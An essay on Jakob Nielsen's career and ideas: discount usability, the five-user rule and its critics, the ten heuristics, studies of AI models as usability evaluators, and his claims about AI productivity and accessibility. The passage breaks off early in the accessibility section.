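# Jakob Nielsen: from usability engineering to commentary on AI

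## Nielsen's career, from Copenhagen to UX Tigers

Jakob Nielsen (born in Copenhagen on October 5, 1957) is a Danish computer scientist and consultant who has worked for more than forty years to make computers easier for ordinary people to use. In the 1990s he became the best-known advocate of testing software and websites on users early, cheaply and often. He co-founded the consulting firm Nielsen Norman Group in 1998, retired from it in 2023, and now writes mostly about artificial intelligence and design.

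Nielsen's work uses three overlapping terms. Usability is how easily, quickly and pleasantly people can learn and use a system. Specialists measure it by watching people use the system. User experience (UX) is the wider field and profession of researching and designing how people use products. Human–computer interaction (HCI) is the academic discipline behind both. Aalborg University's *Kursusgang 1*, a set of Danish lecture slides, places HCI within computer science and describes its aim as shaping interfaces so that people can interact sensibly with the machine.

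### Two computers

Nielsen's parents were both psychologists. His mother tried out new IQ tests on him, and he credits them both with his belief that one can study and measure behavior. In *43 Years in UX*, his 2026 career retrospective, Nielsen traces his interest in computers to 1974, when he was a bored high-school student and a friend, the son of a computer science professor, got a few teenagers access to an obsolete machine in a university basement. The GIER, a 1961 model, filled a room, had 5 KB of memory and took its input from punched paper tape. Hardly anyone else wanted to use it, so whoever sat down at it had the whole computer to himself.

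He went on to study computer science at the same university, where students used a Control Data mainframe. It was many times faster, but he hated it. He shared it with many other users, had to type commands line by line, and found the manuals nearly incomprehensible. Nielsen says this move from a weak but pleasant computer to a powerful but unpleasant one was probably the most critical influence in turning him from conventional computer science to usability. The story is tidy and he told it half a century later, but it fits the standard he has applied ever since, that what a system is like to use matters more than how powerful it is.

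He doesn't name the university, but it was very probably Aarhus. Aarhus University's *Jakob Nielsen receives ACM SigCHI lifetime practice award* describes him as a computer science graduate, and his early report *Three Approaches to Teaching Software Ergonomics* (Nielsen, 1984) came out in an Aarhus series. In it, he compared courses he had taught to graduate students, schoolteachers and specialists in hardware ergonomics. He concluded that such courses need concrete examples of user-friendly systems and of experiments, with theory as a framework for them.

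He received his doctorate from the Technical University of Denmark, but records differ on the date. One lists a 1987 thesis with a Danish title about principles of user-friendliness; another lists *Software Ergonomi*, dated 1988. My guess is that the thesis was dated 1987 and the degree was awarded the next year, which would fit both dates.

Nielsen also worked at IBM's User Interface Institute in Yorktown Heights, New York, where he co-wrote a research report in 1987. By 1990 he was assistant professor of user interface design at the Technical University of Denmark, according to SIGGRAPH's *Jakob Nielsen*, a biography from that year's computer-graphics conference. He recalls that Denmark then had only three jobs in user experience, all of them taken, so most of his students became programmers. His department was also short of money. When he complained to John Gould, his mentor at IBM, Gould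 told him to turn the shortage to his advantage. This led him to develop discount usability, a set of cheap methods for finding design problems.

### Bellcore, Sun and the patents

In 1990 Nielsen moved to the United States to join Bellcore, a research company jointly owned by the regional telephone companies. He had turned down Apple, which wanted him for a next-generation interface project it later cancelled. At Bellcore he drew up the ten usability heuristics, a short checklist still known by his name. By 1994 he had decided that telephone companies were too slow to take advantage of the web, and he left for Sun Microsystems in Silicon Valley as a Distinguished Engineer, a rank held by a tiny share of Sun's technical staff.

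In his first months at Sun, Nielsen worked mainly on a new generation of object-oriented interfaces, with online documentation as a second task, according to a biography from that time published by IW3C2, the body behind the World Wide Web conferences. But Distinguished Engineers chose their own problems, according to Nielsen Norman Group's biography, *Jakob Nielsen*, and he soon spent most of his time on the web. He led the usability work on Sun's website and on its internal network, SunWeb, and in 1994 ran his first tests of how people used such sites.

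He also began to patent his ideas. He counts 79 United States patents, all for inventions from his four years at Sun, while some online biographies credit him with more than a thousand. Patent Leaderboard's *Jakob Nielsen* lists 86 under that name. Oracle, which bought Sun, holds 80 of them. Two chip companies and Lego hold the other six, which presumably belong to namesakes, so his own count is right or off by one. The inventions are mostly small conveniences, such as a way to update bookmarks automatically and a way to enlarge text according to where the reader is looking.

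In 1998 the Stanford professor Terry Winograd invited Nielsen to give a lecture and afterwards showed him around his lab, where a doctoral student named Larry Page demonstrated a new way of ranking search results. Nielsen later offered to invest in Google, the company Page founded with Sergey Brin. Google declined because it already had enough money, but Page asked him to join its advisory board. Nielsen stayed on the board until the company had its own usability experts.

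### The firm, the column and the books

He left Sun that same year and founded Nielsen Norman Group with Don Norman, a cognitive scientist and former vice president of research at Apple. The firm advised companies whose websites and software frustrated people. *Time for a Redesign*, CIO Insight's 2004 profile of Nielsen, lists General Electric, General Motors, UPS and the *Wall Street Journal*'s website among its early clients. The firm also sold research reports on subjects such as company intranets and email newsletters, and later put much of its effort into training. The DropTimes repeats the firm's claim that tens of thousands of professionals have taken its courses and certification. In *About NNg Nielsen Norman Group*, Norman describes the partners as "user advocates" and says the main barriers to good design are social, political and organizational. In GCN's *The Web won't wait for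 long* (1998), an interview from the firm's first weeks, Nielsen argued that public agencies have a greater duty than other organizations to make their sites work for everybody, including new computer users and people with disabilities.

Much of his reputation came from Alertbox, a column he published free on his website, useit.com. The column began in 1995, though some accounts say 1996. HCI Bibliography's *ALERTBOX*, an index of the columns, has an entry from June 1995 about Sun's HotJava browser, and Nielsen dated his ten-year retrospective June 1, 2005. In a typical column, he took one finding, put a number on it and told designers what to do. He reported, for instance, that people looking for a nearby store on a company's website succeeded 63% of the time, and that visitors have time to read at most 28% of the words on an average page.

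The most popular column was *Top Ten Mistakes in Web Design* (Nielsen, 1996), which listed frames first. Frames divided a web page into separately loaded panes, and Nielsen objected that they broke bookmarks, addresses and printouts. Three years later he judged that nine of the ten mistakes still caused severe problems. By 2005 the article had passed two million readers, according to his own figures, which were reproduced in *Jacob Nielsen*, a post on a Microsoft blog. Aarhus University put all the columns together at 175 million page views by the time of his 2013 award.

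He also made forecasts in it, with mixed results. In 1999 he wrote that WAP, an early system for putting web content on mobile phones, would fail, and it did. In 1997 he wrote that classified ads would be the only successful form of web advertising. Search advertising, which matches ads to what the user has just searched for, came fairly close to what he had in mind. But display and social-media advertising also grew into an enormous business, which he had not predicted.

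*Usability Engineering* (1993) is one of Nielsen's two most important books. In it he argued that "user-friendly" is too vague to design for, and split usability into five qualities that a team can set targets for and measure: how fast a beginner learns the system, how fast a practiced user works, how much a returning user remembers, how many errors people make, and how satisfied they are. A team can then treat usability as engineering by testing a design, revising it and testing again. The book is a standard academic reference, and Nielsen announced in February 2026 that it had passed 30,000 citations.

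*Designing Web Usability: The Practice of Simplicity* (1999) reached a far larger public, selling about a quarter of a million copies in 22 languages. It appeared at the height of the dot-com boom, when companies were paying agencies for animated introductions and elaborate graphics. Nielsen held that people come to a site to get something done and that whatever slows them down loses the owner business. He wrote that a home page must first answer "Where am I?" and "What does this site do?", and should have no Home button, since clicking it only reloads the page. To promote usability, he gave about 2,000 press interviews between 1995 and 2005, by his own count. In 2013 SIGCHI, the main professional society for human–computer interaction, gave him its lifetime award for practice.

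### Two disputes and a complaint

Nielsen's bluntness got him into public arguments, and two from 2012 offer a partial check on his judgment. That October, Microsoft released Windows 8, which combined the familiar desktop with a second interface of large, flat tiles made for touchscreens. Laptop Mag's *Usability Expert Says Windows 8's UI is 'Weak on Tablets, Terrible for PCs'* reported that Nielsen had twelve experienced PC users try it on ordinary computers and on Microsoft's Surface tablet. In his November Alertbox column, *Windows 8* (2012), he wrote that the system hid its features and made people keep two environments in mind. Many testers never clicked "Change PC settings" because it looked like a label. None managed to show a second area on the screen, and Nielsen proposed renaming the product "Microsoft Window." He objected more deeply to using one interface for two very different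 kinds of machine, which he called the "true strategic mistake" in Computerworld's *Windows 8 UI strategic mistake argues design guru*.

In MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft Has Been Watching, and It Says You're Getting Used to Windows 8* (2012), the Windows executive Julie Larson-Green used the company's own usage data to argue that people were adapting. Nielsen agreed that people could plausibly learn the system but doubted that her indicators captured its problems. In *Why Jakob Nielsen's Windows 8 critique is old school thinking* (2012), a commentary posted on a technology forum, Asrokhel objected that Nielsen's method leads only to incremental improvements, and cited Steve Jobs's boast that Apple did no market research for the iPad. The objection has some merit, because a one-hour test with experienced PC users records their initial shock at a new design as well as its lasting faults.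 Nielsen had also found the first iPad apps inconsistent and error-prone in 2010, and the iPad sold extremely well.

Later events mostly supported Nielsen's criticism of Windows 8. Microsoft issued a corrective version, Windows 8.1, within a year, and in 2015 replaced the design with Windows 10, which brought back the Start menu and let the new apps run in ordinary windows. PC sales also fell after the Windows 8 launch, but tablets were taking buyers away, so the drop is weaker evidence than Microsoft's design changes. His strategic argument held up less well, because Microsoft kept a single system for PCs and tablets in Windows 10 and made the interface adapt to the device.

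The dispute over mobile websites was about the same idea. In 2012 Nielsen advised companies to build a separate site for phones, with fewer features, less text and larger buttons, and to link it to the full version. Many web designers were by then adopting responsive design, in which one set of pages rearranges itself to fit the screen. Critics, including Josh Clark in *.net* magazine and Bruce Lawson of the browser company Opera, argued that people do everything on their phones, so a cut-down site withholds things its visitors want. Nielsen replied that he was writing about what users need, not how to program it.

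Responsive design has largely replaced separate mobile sites. Nielsen was right that a page made for a large monitor works badly on a phone, which his critics never denied. But he was wrong to assume that two designs required two sites and that phone users would want less. In both disputes, his observations of users held up better than the solutions he based on them.

Visual designers had an older complaint. They said he focused on whether people could complete a task and neglected typography, visual hierarchy and attractiveness, which all affect how people read a page and whether they trust it. He gave them reason to complain in Times Higher Education's *'Guru of web usability' speaks* (2000), where he dismissed the expensive web work of the period as "glamorous design that simply does not work." Eugene Wei, an early Amazon employee, recalled in *Jakob Nielsen* that senior people there thought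 highly of Nielsen, and that many designers later attacked his ideas, some with good reason and others apparently for the pleasure of taking down the biggest name in the field.

### Retirement and UX Tigers

Nielsen retired from the firm on April 1, 2023, and Kara Pernice took over as chief executive. He kept a seat on the board until February 2024. A month before he retired, he appeared on the NN/g UX Podcast episode *The Evolution of UX* (2023) and discussed whether generative AI was a passing phase or the next chapter of UX work.

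In 2023 Nielsen founded UX Tigers, a website for his articles and videos, and he also publishes his writing in a Substack newsletter. AI was a main subject from the start. That August he asked whether AI would raise or hold down wages, and in September he compared current AI products to the text-only web browsers of 1992. Alongside long articles he publishes a "UX Roundup" of short items. Topics in the February 16, 2026 issue included AI coding, AI video and creative work with AI. He still writes about the basics of usability, including a cartoon version of the ten heuristics, and he illustrates his articles with AI image generators such as Midjourney.

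## Discount usability: five test users and ten heuristics

Discount usability, the idea that made Nielsen's name, combines simple prototypes, tests with about five users, and expert review against a short list of principles. He first argued for it in a 1989 conference paper, *Usability Engineering at a Discount*. Researchers at the time thought of a proper evaluation as a laboratory study with many participants and careful statistics, and hardly any company ran one. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) cited a survey of Danish companies that developed software. Only 6% asked users to think aloud while trying out a system, and none used any other kind of experiment or formal analysis. According to British studies that Nielsen cited in *Guerrilla HCI* (1994), developers thought the available methods were slow and expensive, and the methods' complexity put people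 off.

Nielsen compared the cheap test with what most teams actually did, which was no testing at all. Even a crude method is better than that, and if it is cheap enough, the team will use it again on the next version and the next project. Opponents thought he was lowering the profession's standards. In a 1995 conference debate, they asked who would trust a bridge built by a "heuristic civil engineer." Nielsen answered that perfect techniques improve nothing unless a project uses them.

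The prototype can be a few sheets of paper, or a few screens that work only for the task in the test. For the user test, a designer gives one person at a time a realistic task, asks them to say what they are thinking as they go, and takes notes. The designer doesn't help, because the test is meant to show where people get stuck. The expert review, called heuristic evaluation, needs no users.

Much of the saving comes from skipping elaborate preparation and data analysis. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, estimated that such a simplified test costs $2,600 plus $410 per user. They also cited another estimate of $8,000 plus $2,000 per user for user testing. For five users, the totals are $4,650 and $18,000.

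### The arithmetic of five users

The number five comes from a simple model that Nielsen built with Thomas Landauer, a colleague at Bellcore. Suppose every test user has the same chance, L, of revealing a given problem. The chance that one user misses it is 1 − L. If users don't influence one another, the chance that all n of them miss it is (1 − L)^n. The share of problems that at least one user reveals is therefore, on average:

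1 − (1 − L)^n

Nielsen and Landauer fitted this curve to data from eleven evaluations and got an average L of 0.31. At that value, five users reveal about 84% of the problems and fifteen reveal about 99.6%. The first user reveals the most new problems, and later users increasingly run into ones the team has already seen.

The share of problems that five users find depends on L. If L is 0.10, they find only 41%, and it takes eighteen users to pass 84%. The average of 0.31 is also shaky. Only five of the eleven evaluations behind it were user tests; the other six were heuristic evaluations, and the values ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. The lowest came from a user test of an office package with a spreadsheet, a word processor and a file system, where five users would find just 47% of the problems. Fifteen people took part in that test, and more than half of the 145 problems it revealed each affected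 only one person.

The model is also too optimistic because it treats every problem as equally easy to find. Say half the problems have an L of 0.52 and half an L of 0.10. The average is still 0.31, but five users will find 97% of the easy problems and 41% of the hard ones, or 69% overall.

Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, the column that popularized the rule, accepted that finding nearly all usability problems takes at least fifteen users. But he advised a team with the budget for fifteen to split them into three rounds of five and redesign after each round. The benefit comes from the redesigns, since three groups of five would find no more than one group of fifteen if the design never changed. A fix that looks right to the designer may fail or cause a new problem, which the next round may catch. Surface problems also hide deeper ones. If people can't get past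 a confusing label on the home page, testing won't reveal much about how the site organizes its information until someone fixes the label.

Nielsen did not recommend fifteen rounds with one user each, because one person may behave oddly and every round has fixed costs. He made an exception for sites with very different kinds of users, such as parents and children, and recommended testing three or four people from each group.

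The best number of users per round of testing depends on how much a new version costs to produce. For a medium-large project, Nielsen and Landauer assumed that a test cost $3,000 plus $1,000 per user and that each problem found was worth $15,000. The return per dollar was highest at 3.2 users. When they added $20,000 for producing each new version, it was highest at 6.7 users. Five is a sensible number between the two, though a team that can redesign cheaply gets a better return with fewer.

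### How a heuristic evaluation works

A team first recruits evaluators. UBC's *Supp Notes*, a university course handout, recommends three to five for a medium-sized project, usually usability specialists, and preferably people who weren't close to the product's development. The team tells them who the users are and what those users want to do. Each evaluator then goes through the interface alone, typically once to get a feel for the whole and again to examine the details, and writes down every problem and the principle it violates. After everyone has finished, the evaluators merge their lists, then rate each problem from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (a catastrophe, to fix before release) so the team knows which to fix first.

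The evaluators work alone because different people notice different things. Nielsen and Molich, then at the Danish company Baltica, ran four experiments with groups of 34 to 77 people. The participants were computer science students and readers of a Danish computer magazine, who examined small systems such as a telephone line for bus information. The average evaluator found 51% of the known problems in the easiest system and 20% in the hardest. But some weak evaluators caught hard problems that strong ones had missed, so pooling their reports helped a great deal. Nielsen and Molich expected five people together to find about two-thirds of the problems.

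The number of problems found also depends on the evaluator's expertise. In data that Nielsen and Landauer reused, one non-specialist found on average 22% of the problems in a telephone banking system. A usability specialist found 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of system found 60%.

The list of principles began with nine, which Molich and Nielsen had drawn from their teaching and consulting. Existing guideline collections ran to about a thousand rules, and they wanted something they could present in a single lecture. In 1994 Nielsen revised the list using factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying patterns in a large set of scores. He scored how well each of 101 published principles explained each of 249 usability problems from past projects, and looked for a small set that covered as many of the problems as possible. "Speak the user's language"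 became "match between system and the real world," and "provide clearly marked exits" became "user control and freedom." He also added a tenth heuristic, on help. The list now reads:

1. **Visibility of system status:** users can always see what is going on.
2. **Match between system and the real world:** the words and conventions are ones users already know.
3. **User control and freedom:** users can undo an action or leave a screen they opened by mistake.
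4. **Consistency and standards:** the same word or symbol always means the same thing, as it does in other products.
5. **Error prevention:** the design makes mistakes hard to commit.
6. **Recognition rather than recall:** users choose from what they can see and don't have to remember it.
7. **Flexibility and efficiency of use:** practiced users have shortcuts.
8. **Aesthetic and minimalist design:** screens leave out whatever users don't need.
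9. **Help users recognize, diagnose and recover from errors:** messages explain in plain words what went wrong and what to do next.
10. **Help and documentation:** users can find brief, practical instructions when they need them.

Suppose a patient on a clinic's online booking page presses "Book," sees nothing happen for eight seconds, presses it again and ends up with two appointments. The page has violated the heuristic "visibility of system status." It also lists doctors under internal department codes that patients don't know, which violates "match between system and the real world." The next screen asks her to type in the time she chose but no longer displays it, so she has to recall the time instead of recognizing it. When she enters her birth date in the wrong order, the page displays "Error 422" and clears the form. A better message would help her recover, and separate boxes for day,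 month and year would have prevented the mistake.

An evaluator can spot all of this without a patient present, but can't tell how many patients would get stuck. Much of the criticism of the method starts from that limitation.

### The critics and Nielsen's replies

The best-known challenge to the rule of five came from tests of websites. Spool and Schroeder (2001), in *Testing web sites*, watched 49 people do the same task on four live sites, and reported that their results differed sharply from Nielsen's rule. Perfetti, in *Eight is Not Enough*, described how Spool's consulting firm tested an online music store. Eighteen people who had bought music online received money to spend on CDs they wanted. They ran into 247 obstacles, and the firm estimated that the site had more than 600.

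According to Perfetti, the first five users revealed 35% of the problems. She presumably meant 35% of the 247 found, or about 86. If she had meant 35% of the estimated total of 600, the other thirteen users would have added only 37, but she says that each user added more than five. If she meant 35% of the 247, the first five users found about 14% of the estimated total.

Perfetti's explanation was that no two people looked for the same product or approached the site in the same way, whereas earlier studies had tested software that confined people to a few activities. In the model's terms, L was very low. Nielsen answered this kind of objection by saying that a big site needs several small tests, each covering a few features, because nobody can do more than a handful of tasks before tiring. That works for a checkout page, which every buyer goes through, but less well for browsing, where the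 variety comes from the shoppers.

The two sides were closer in practice than their titles suggest. Perfetti recommended bringing in a user or two every week. Schroeder, in *Usability Myths Need Reality Checks*, pointed out that the 1993 paper contained no claim that five users were enough for all software. He thought the rule had spread because it gave teams a number they could afford and mathematics to defend it.

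In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), Faulkner tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them to see what smaller tests would have found. Groups of five found 85.55% of the problems on average, almost exactly Nielsen's figure, according to the table of her results in UXmatters' *How to Determine the Right Number of Participants for Usability Studies* (2016). But individual groups of five found anywhere from 55% to 99%, and a team that runs only one test can't tell where in that range its result falls. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%.

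Nielsen's three rounds are a partial remedy for teams that run them, since the second group will probably catch much of what an unlucky first group missed. But Experience Dynamics, a consultancy, doubted in *The 5 User Sample Size myth* that any agile team (one that releases software in short cycles) would put up with four rounds of testing and redesign. I think this is the most damaging practical objection. A team that tests five people once and then releases the product takes the risk Faulkner measured without getting the benefit Nielsen promised.

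Problem counts also don't show how severe the missed problems are. Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, found that the formula held for simple counts in their own data but could be highly misleading once they considered frequency and severity. Nielsen and Landauer had cited evidence that severe problems are easier to find, much easier in user tests and slightly easier in heuristic evaluations. But James Lewis, who had supplied some of their data, found no link between severity and ease of discovery in a 1994 study, so the problems a team misses may not be minor.

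In *Damaged Merchandise?* (1998), Wayne Gray and Marilyn Salzman re-examined five influential experiments, some of them Nielsen's, that compared ways of evaluating interfaces, and concluded that flaws in the designs undermined the results. Some experiments had so few evaluators per method that one unusually good or bad evaluator could decide the outcome. Counting the problems each method produced was also a poor measure, because a problem that an expert predicts may never trouble a user. These flaws weaken any claim that heuristic evaluation beats other methods, but not the more modest claim that it finds some real problems cheaply.

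Other critics say that nobody ever validated the heuristics, and they are partly right. Nielsen's 1994 analysis is evidence that the heuristics can explain problems people had already identified, but it couldn't show whether evaluators who use the heuristics find more real problems than equally skilled evaluators who don't.

Nielsen and Molich admitted in 1990 that they hadn't checked their usability problems against user tests. They argued that most of the problems were obvious by the standards of the field, and that with at least 34 people working through each system, any major problem would surely have annoyed someone enough to report it. The second argument is a decent reason to doubt that they missed major problems, but it doesn't address false alarms, which they noticed few of and didn't count. They did recommend user tests as a supplement, and to settle disagreements within a team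 about a finding.

### AI models as evaluators

Nielsen's ten heuristics fit easily into a prompt, and several research groups have tested whether AI models can do the evaluators' job. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) gave GPT-4 screenshots from an apartment-rental app and a language-learning app, and hired ten freelance designers, five for each app. GPT-4 found 73% and 77% of the problems, while the groups of five designers found 57% and 63%. A single designer found 17% or 18% on average. The designers' performance also dropped as they moved from one task to the next, while GPT-4's did not.

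However, GPT-4 raised many more false alarms than the designers. The researchers judged that about a third of the issues it reported (95 of 279) weren't problems, compared with 6% of the designers'. For example, it flagged the phone's own Wi-Fi icon. The designers also found slightly more of the 14 most severe problems, 10 compared with GPT-4's 9.

Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues got a much worse result from a newer model in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025). They gave GPT-4o 20 screenshots from a public Brazilian website about mining, for which three experts had earlier listed 66 problems. GPT-4o found 14 of them. It also reported 27 valid problems that the experts had missed and 27 false alarms. A third of the false alarms were about things a still image can't show, such as missing feedback after a click.

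Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the scoring. Zhong and colleagues counted GPT-4's own valid findings in the total, while the 14 out of 66 measures only overlap with a human list. When all valid findings from the Brazilian site are pooled, GPT-4o found 41 of 93 problems and the experts found 66, which is a much smaller gap.

Video removes some of the limits of still images. Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash screen recordings of people carrying out tasks (*Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). For each recording, 95 software engineers and advanced students rated the three findings the model ranked as most severe. Plausibility averaged about 4 out of 5. This is encouraging for teams without a usability specialist, but engineers can find a problem plausible even if no user would have it.

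The best models of late 2026 are far ahead of these three, so the error rates are probably out of date. But none of the three studies checked the models' findings against user tests, the same gap Nielsen and Molich left in 1990.

### Finding problems or improving the design

Much of the disagreement over five users is about the purpose of a test. A team that needs a nearly complete list of problems, for a medical device for example, needs many more than five users, and the relevant figure is the share of problems found by Faulkner's worst groups. For a team that wants a better design by next month, fixing the problems it finds and testing again matters more than the share it finds. Nielsen was writing for teams of the second kind, but he promoted the rule with a figure about completeness, 85% of problems found, and many readers remembered only that figure.

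There is little evidence on whether repeated tests with five users produce better designs than one large test. In 1993 Nielsen published four case studies of repeated redesign, in which usability improved by a median of 38% from one version to the next. He had no comparison group that spent the same money on one large test, so the figure supports redesigning and retesting in general, but not rounds of five in particular.

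An experiment could settle it. Researchers would give several dozen teams the same flawed website. A third of the teams would test fifteen users at once and then redesign, a third would run three rounds of five, and the rest would test five users once and stop, as many real teams do. A large group of new users would then try all the finished sites, and the researchers would compare how many people completed their tasks, how long they took and how many serious errors they made. If the sites from the three-round teams did clearly better, it would matter little that five users miss many problems. If the sites from the teams that tested fifteen users at once did better, Nielsen's advice would be wrong for that kind of site, even where his formula is right.

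## AI as a new kind of interface: productivity and accessibility

Nielsen (2023) argued in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* that AI was introducing the third kind of user interface in the history of computing. The article came out in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT.

The first kind, batch processing, dates from about 1945. Users wrote out all their instructions in advance, handed them in as a deck of punched cards and collected a printout later, often the next morning. The second kind arrived around 1964, when time-sharing let many people use one computer at once. Users could give one command, look at the result and decide on the next. Nielsen includes graphical interfaces in this second kind because clicking an icon still orders the computer to take a single step. In the third kind, which he calls "intent-based outcome specification", users state the result they want and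 the computer works out the steps.

Smashing Magazine's *The Death Of The Button* (2026) gives the example of a traveler who wants a nonstop flight to Chicago next weekend, for under $300, that lands before five in the afternoon. With batch processing, she would have to put the whole procedure on punch cards: read the file of flights, drop those with a stop, drop those over $300 or landing after five, sort the rest by price and print them. If she got the date wrong, she would find out the next day and have to start again.

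On a travel website, a user enters the cities and dates, presses a search button, filters out flights with stops, sorts by price and clicks through the checkout. This takes her a dozen steps, but she sees the result of each. If a $310 flight is over her budget but lands two hours earlier, she can decide her budget was too strict.

With an AI system, she types or says her request and gets one suitable flight. She skips all the steps, but she may never learn about the $310 flight.

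Nielsen saw this drawback from the start. He wrote that the new paradigm completely reverses the "locus of control," and that people who don't know how a computer reached a result will find it harder to correct. As an example, he asked an image generator for a science-fiction magazine cover with a cowboy in a space suit. He got four pictures in a few seconds, where Photoshop would have taken hundreds of commands. But he didn't like the space suits, and the tools of the time offered little help in refining the pictures gradually.

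The third paradigm is less new than the title of his article implies. A query in SQL, a database language from the 1970s, also describes the result and leaves the procedure to the machine. AI can handle a wider range of requests and lets people make them in ordinary language. The paradigms also follow one another less neatly than they seemed to in 2023. In *Intent by Discovery*, his 2026 account of the same idea, Nielsen points out that AI systems that work for hours on one request bring back the long waits of batch processing. He wants them to agree on a time limit, a cost limit and a definition of "done" before they start.

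### People who struggle to write prompts

Nielsen's main reservation about chatbots was that they require people to write. He thought half the people in rich countries probably couldn't express themselves well enough to get good results from the chatbots of 2023. He later called this problem the "articulation barrier" in an article that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog.

The estimate comes from reading surveys. Nielsen says about 40% of American adults have low literacy, as do about 25% in Japan, the lowest share among the countries surveyed. Since writing is harder than reading, he expects these people to have trouble with prompts. That is plausible, but a reading score is only indirect evidence. Someone who reads poorly may still manage to ask for a flight, particularly by voice and if the system asks about anything unclear. Nielsen's own remedies include such questions, along with galleries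 of examples to choose from and a stored list of preferences that the user can inspect and correct.

He also expected the buttons and menus of graphical user interfaces (GUIs) to survive alongside prompts, and called himself a "GUI bigot". This forecast has held up. In late 2026, the interface designer Ilya Birman complained in *Interfaces in the Age of AI* that ChatGPT had filled up with sidebars, modes and switches.

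### How Nielsen got to 66%

In 2023, Nielsen reported in *AI Vastly Improves Productivity for Business Users and Reduces Skill Gaps* that generative AI raised the productivity of business users by 66%, an average of three studies.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company for several months. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. Those with the assistant handled 13.8% more inquiries per hour. The weakest fifth of agents improved by 35%, while the best fifth hardly improved at all.

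Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT asked 444 professionals to write two business documents each, such as a press release or a short report. Everyone wrote the first one unaided, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. The second document took 17 minutes with ChatGPT and 27 without, so a person could write 59% more documents in the same time. Graders who didn't know which were which gave the ChatGPT documents 4.5 out of 7 on average and the others 3.8.

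For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server. They gave a randomly chosen group GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it. Nielsen converted these times into 126% more projects per week. The researchers checked that the programs passed twelve tests, but didn't otherwise assess the quality of the code.

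Nielsen then took the simple average:

(13.8 + 59 + 126) / 3 ≈ 66

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the choice of average. If each participant counts equally, the gain falls to about 19%, because the 5,000 support agents far outnumber the other participants. A worker who divided the day evenly among the three kinds of task would gain 54%. None of these figures measures the gain for office work as a whole, because nobody chose the three tasks to represent it.

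Almost two-thirds of the total comes from the programming study, which is also the least certain of the three. Its 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, or a productivity gain of 27% to about 800% in Nielsen's terms. With a gain of 27%, the average of the three studies would be 33%.

Nielsen compared his 66% productivity gain with growth in American labor productivity, which had averaged 1.4% a year, and concluded that AI was worth 47 years of progress. He got 47 by dividing 66 by 1.4, but with compound growth a 66% gain takes only about 36 years. A bigger flaw is that national productivity covers everything people do at work, while the three studies covered only tasks that AI could help with.

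Nielsen listed this limitation among his caveats. He also expected better models and more practice to increase the gains. He had no data on the size of these effects, so he assumed they would cancel out and kept 66% as his estimate for all business users. He was more careful about his own profession, guessing that AI would double the speed of UX work but only for half of it, a 33% gain overall. If AI likewise helped with half of other office work, a 66% gain on that half would come to 25% overall.

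He also reversed one finding when he wrote, as evidence that AI helps weaker workers most, that programmers who coded fewer hours a day gained more from Copilot. Peng and colleagues found that those who coded more hours gained more. They did find larger gains among programmers with fewer years of experience, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The three studies support the narrower claim that even the AI tools of 2022 and 2023 made people considerably faster at short, well-defined tasks. In two of the studies, the weakest workers clearly gained the most.

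### What later studies found

Larger studies found smaller gains for programmers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, about a fifth of the programming gain Nielsen included in his average. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, every later study of a broader group of programmers found a smaller gain than the original Copilot experiment. But these field experiments tested tools that suggest the next piece of code, so they're a poor guide to the gains from today's agents, which can carry out a whole programming task.

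In their revised study of customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an average gain of 15%, close to the original figure. They also found small declines in quality among the most experienced and skilled agents. Nielsen had noticed that experienced agents were the least likely to follow the AI's suggestions, and thought their experience was working against them. The decline in quality suggests that they sometimes had good reason to ignore the AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where the weakest fifth of agents followed AI suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth 18%.

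Doing tasks faster doesn't necessarily change a whole job. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation (Fortune, 2025).

Maria Rosala and Rachel Banawa surveyed 521 UX practitioners for *AI in UX*, published in October 2026 by Nielsen's former firm, Nielsen Norman Group. Nearly all had AI tools at work, and two-thirds used at least one agent. They reported saving time on nearly every task. Yet they rated their feelings about AI at work at only 3.57 out of 5, and 69% of those who left a comment wrote something negative. Rosala and Banawa attribute this to orders to use AI, unreliable output and inflated expectations, which they say offset the gains. More than half of respondents named output quality as a barrier.

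The survey partly confirms what Nielsen guessed in 2023. Practitioners used AI most for desk work such as coding and background research, and least for work with users, which he had expected to stay slow because AI doesn't shorten a customer visit. Nielsen (2026) reported in *UX Roundup* in August 2026 that AI interviewers mostly failed to probe deeply. But the survey can't confirm his number, because the time savings are the respondents' own estimates, and Nielsen has always warned against relying on what people say about their own performance. The Copilot experiment supports his warning, since the programmers estimated a gain of 35% when their time had fallen by 56%.

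### "Accessibility Has Failed"

In *Accessibility Has Failed*, published on February 29, 2024, Nielsen applied his ideas about AI to accessibility, the design of systems that disabled people can use (Nielsen, 2024). Many accessibility specialists criticized the article.

Nielsen's argument starts from the claim that computers are still difficult, slow and unpleasant for disabled users after about thirty years of accessibility work, including his own since 1996. He judges this by the same usability measures he uses for everyone else.

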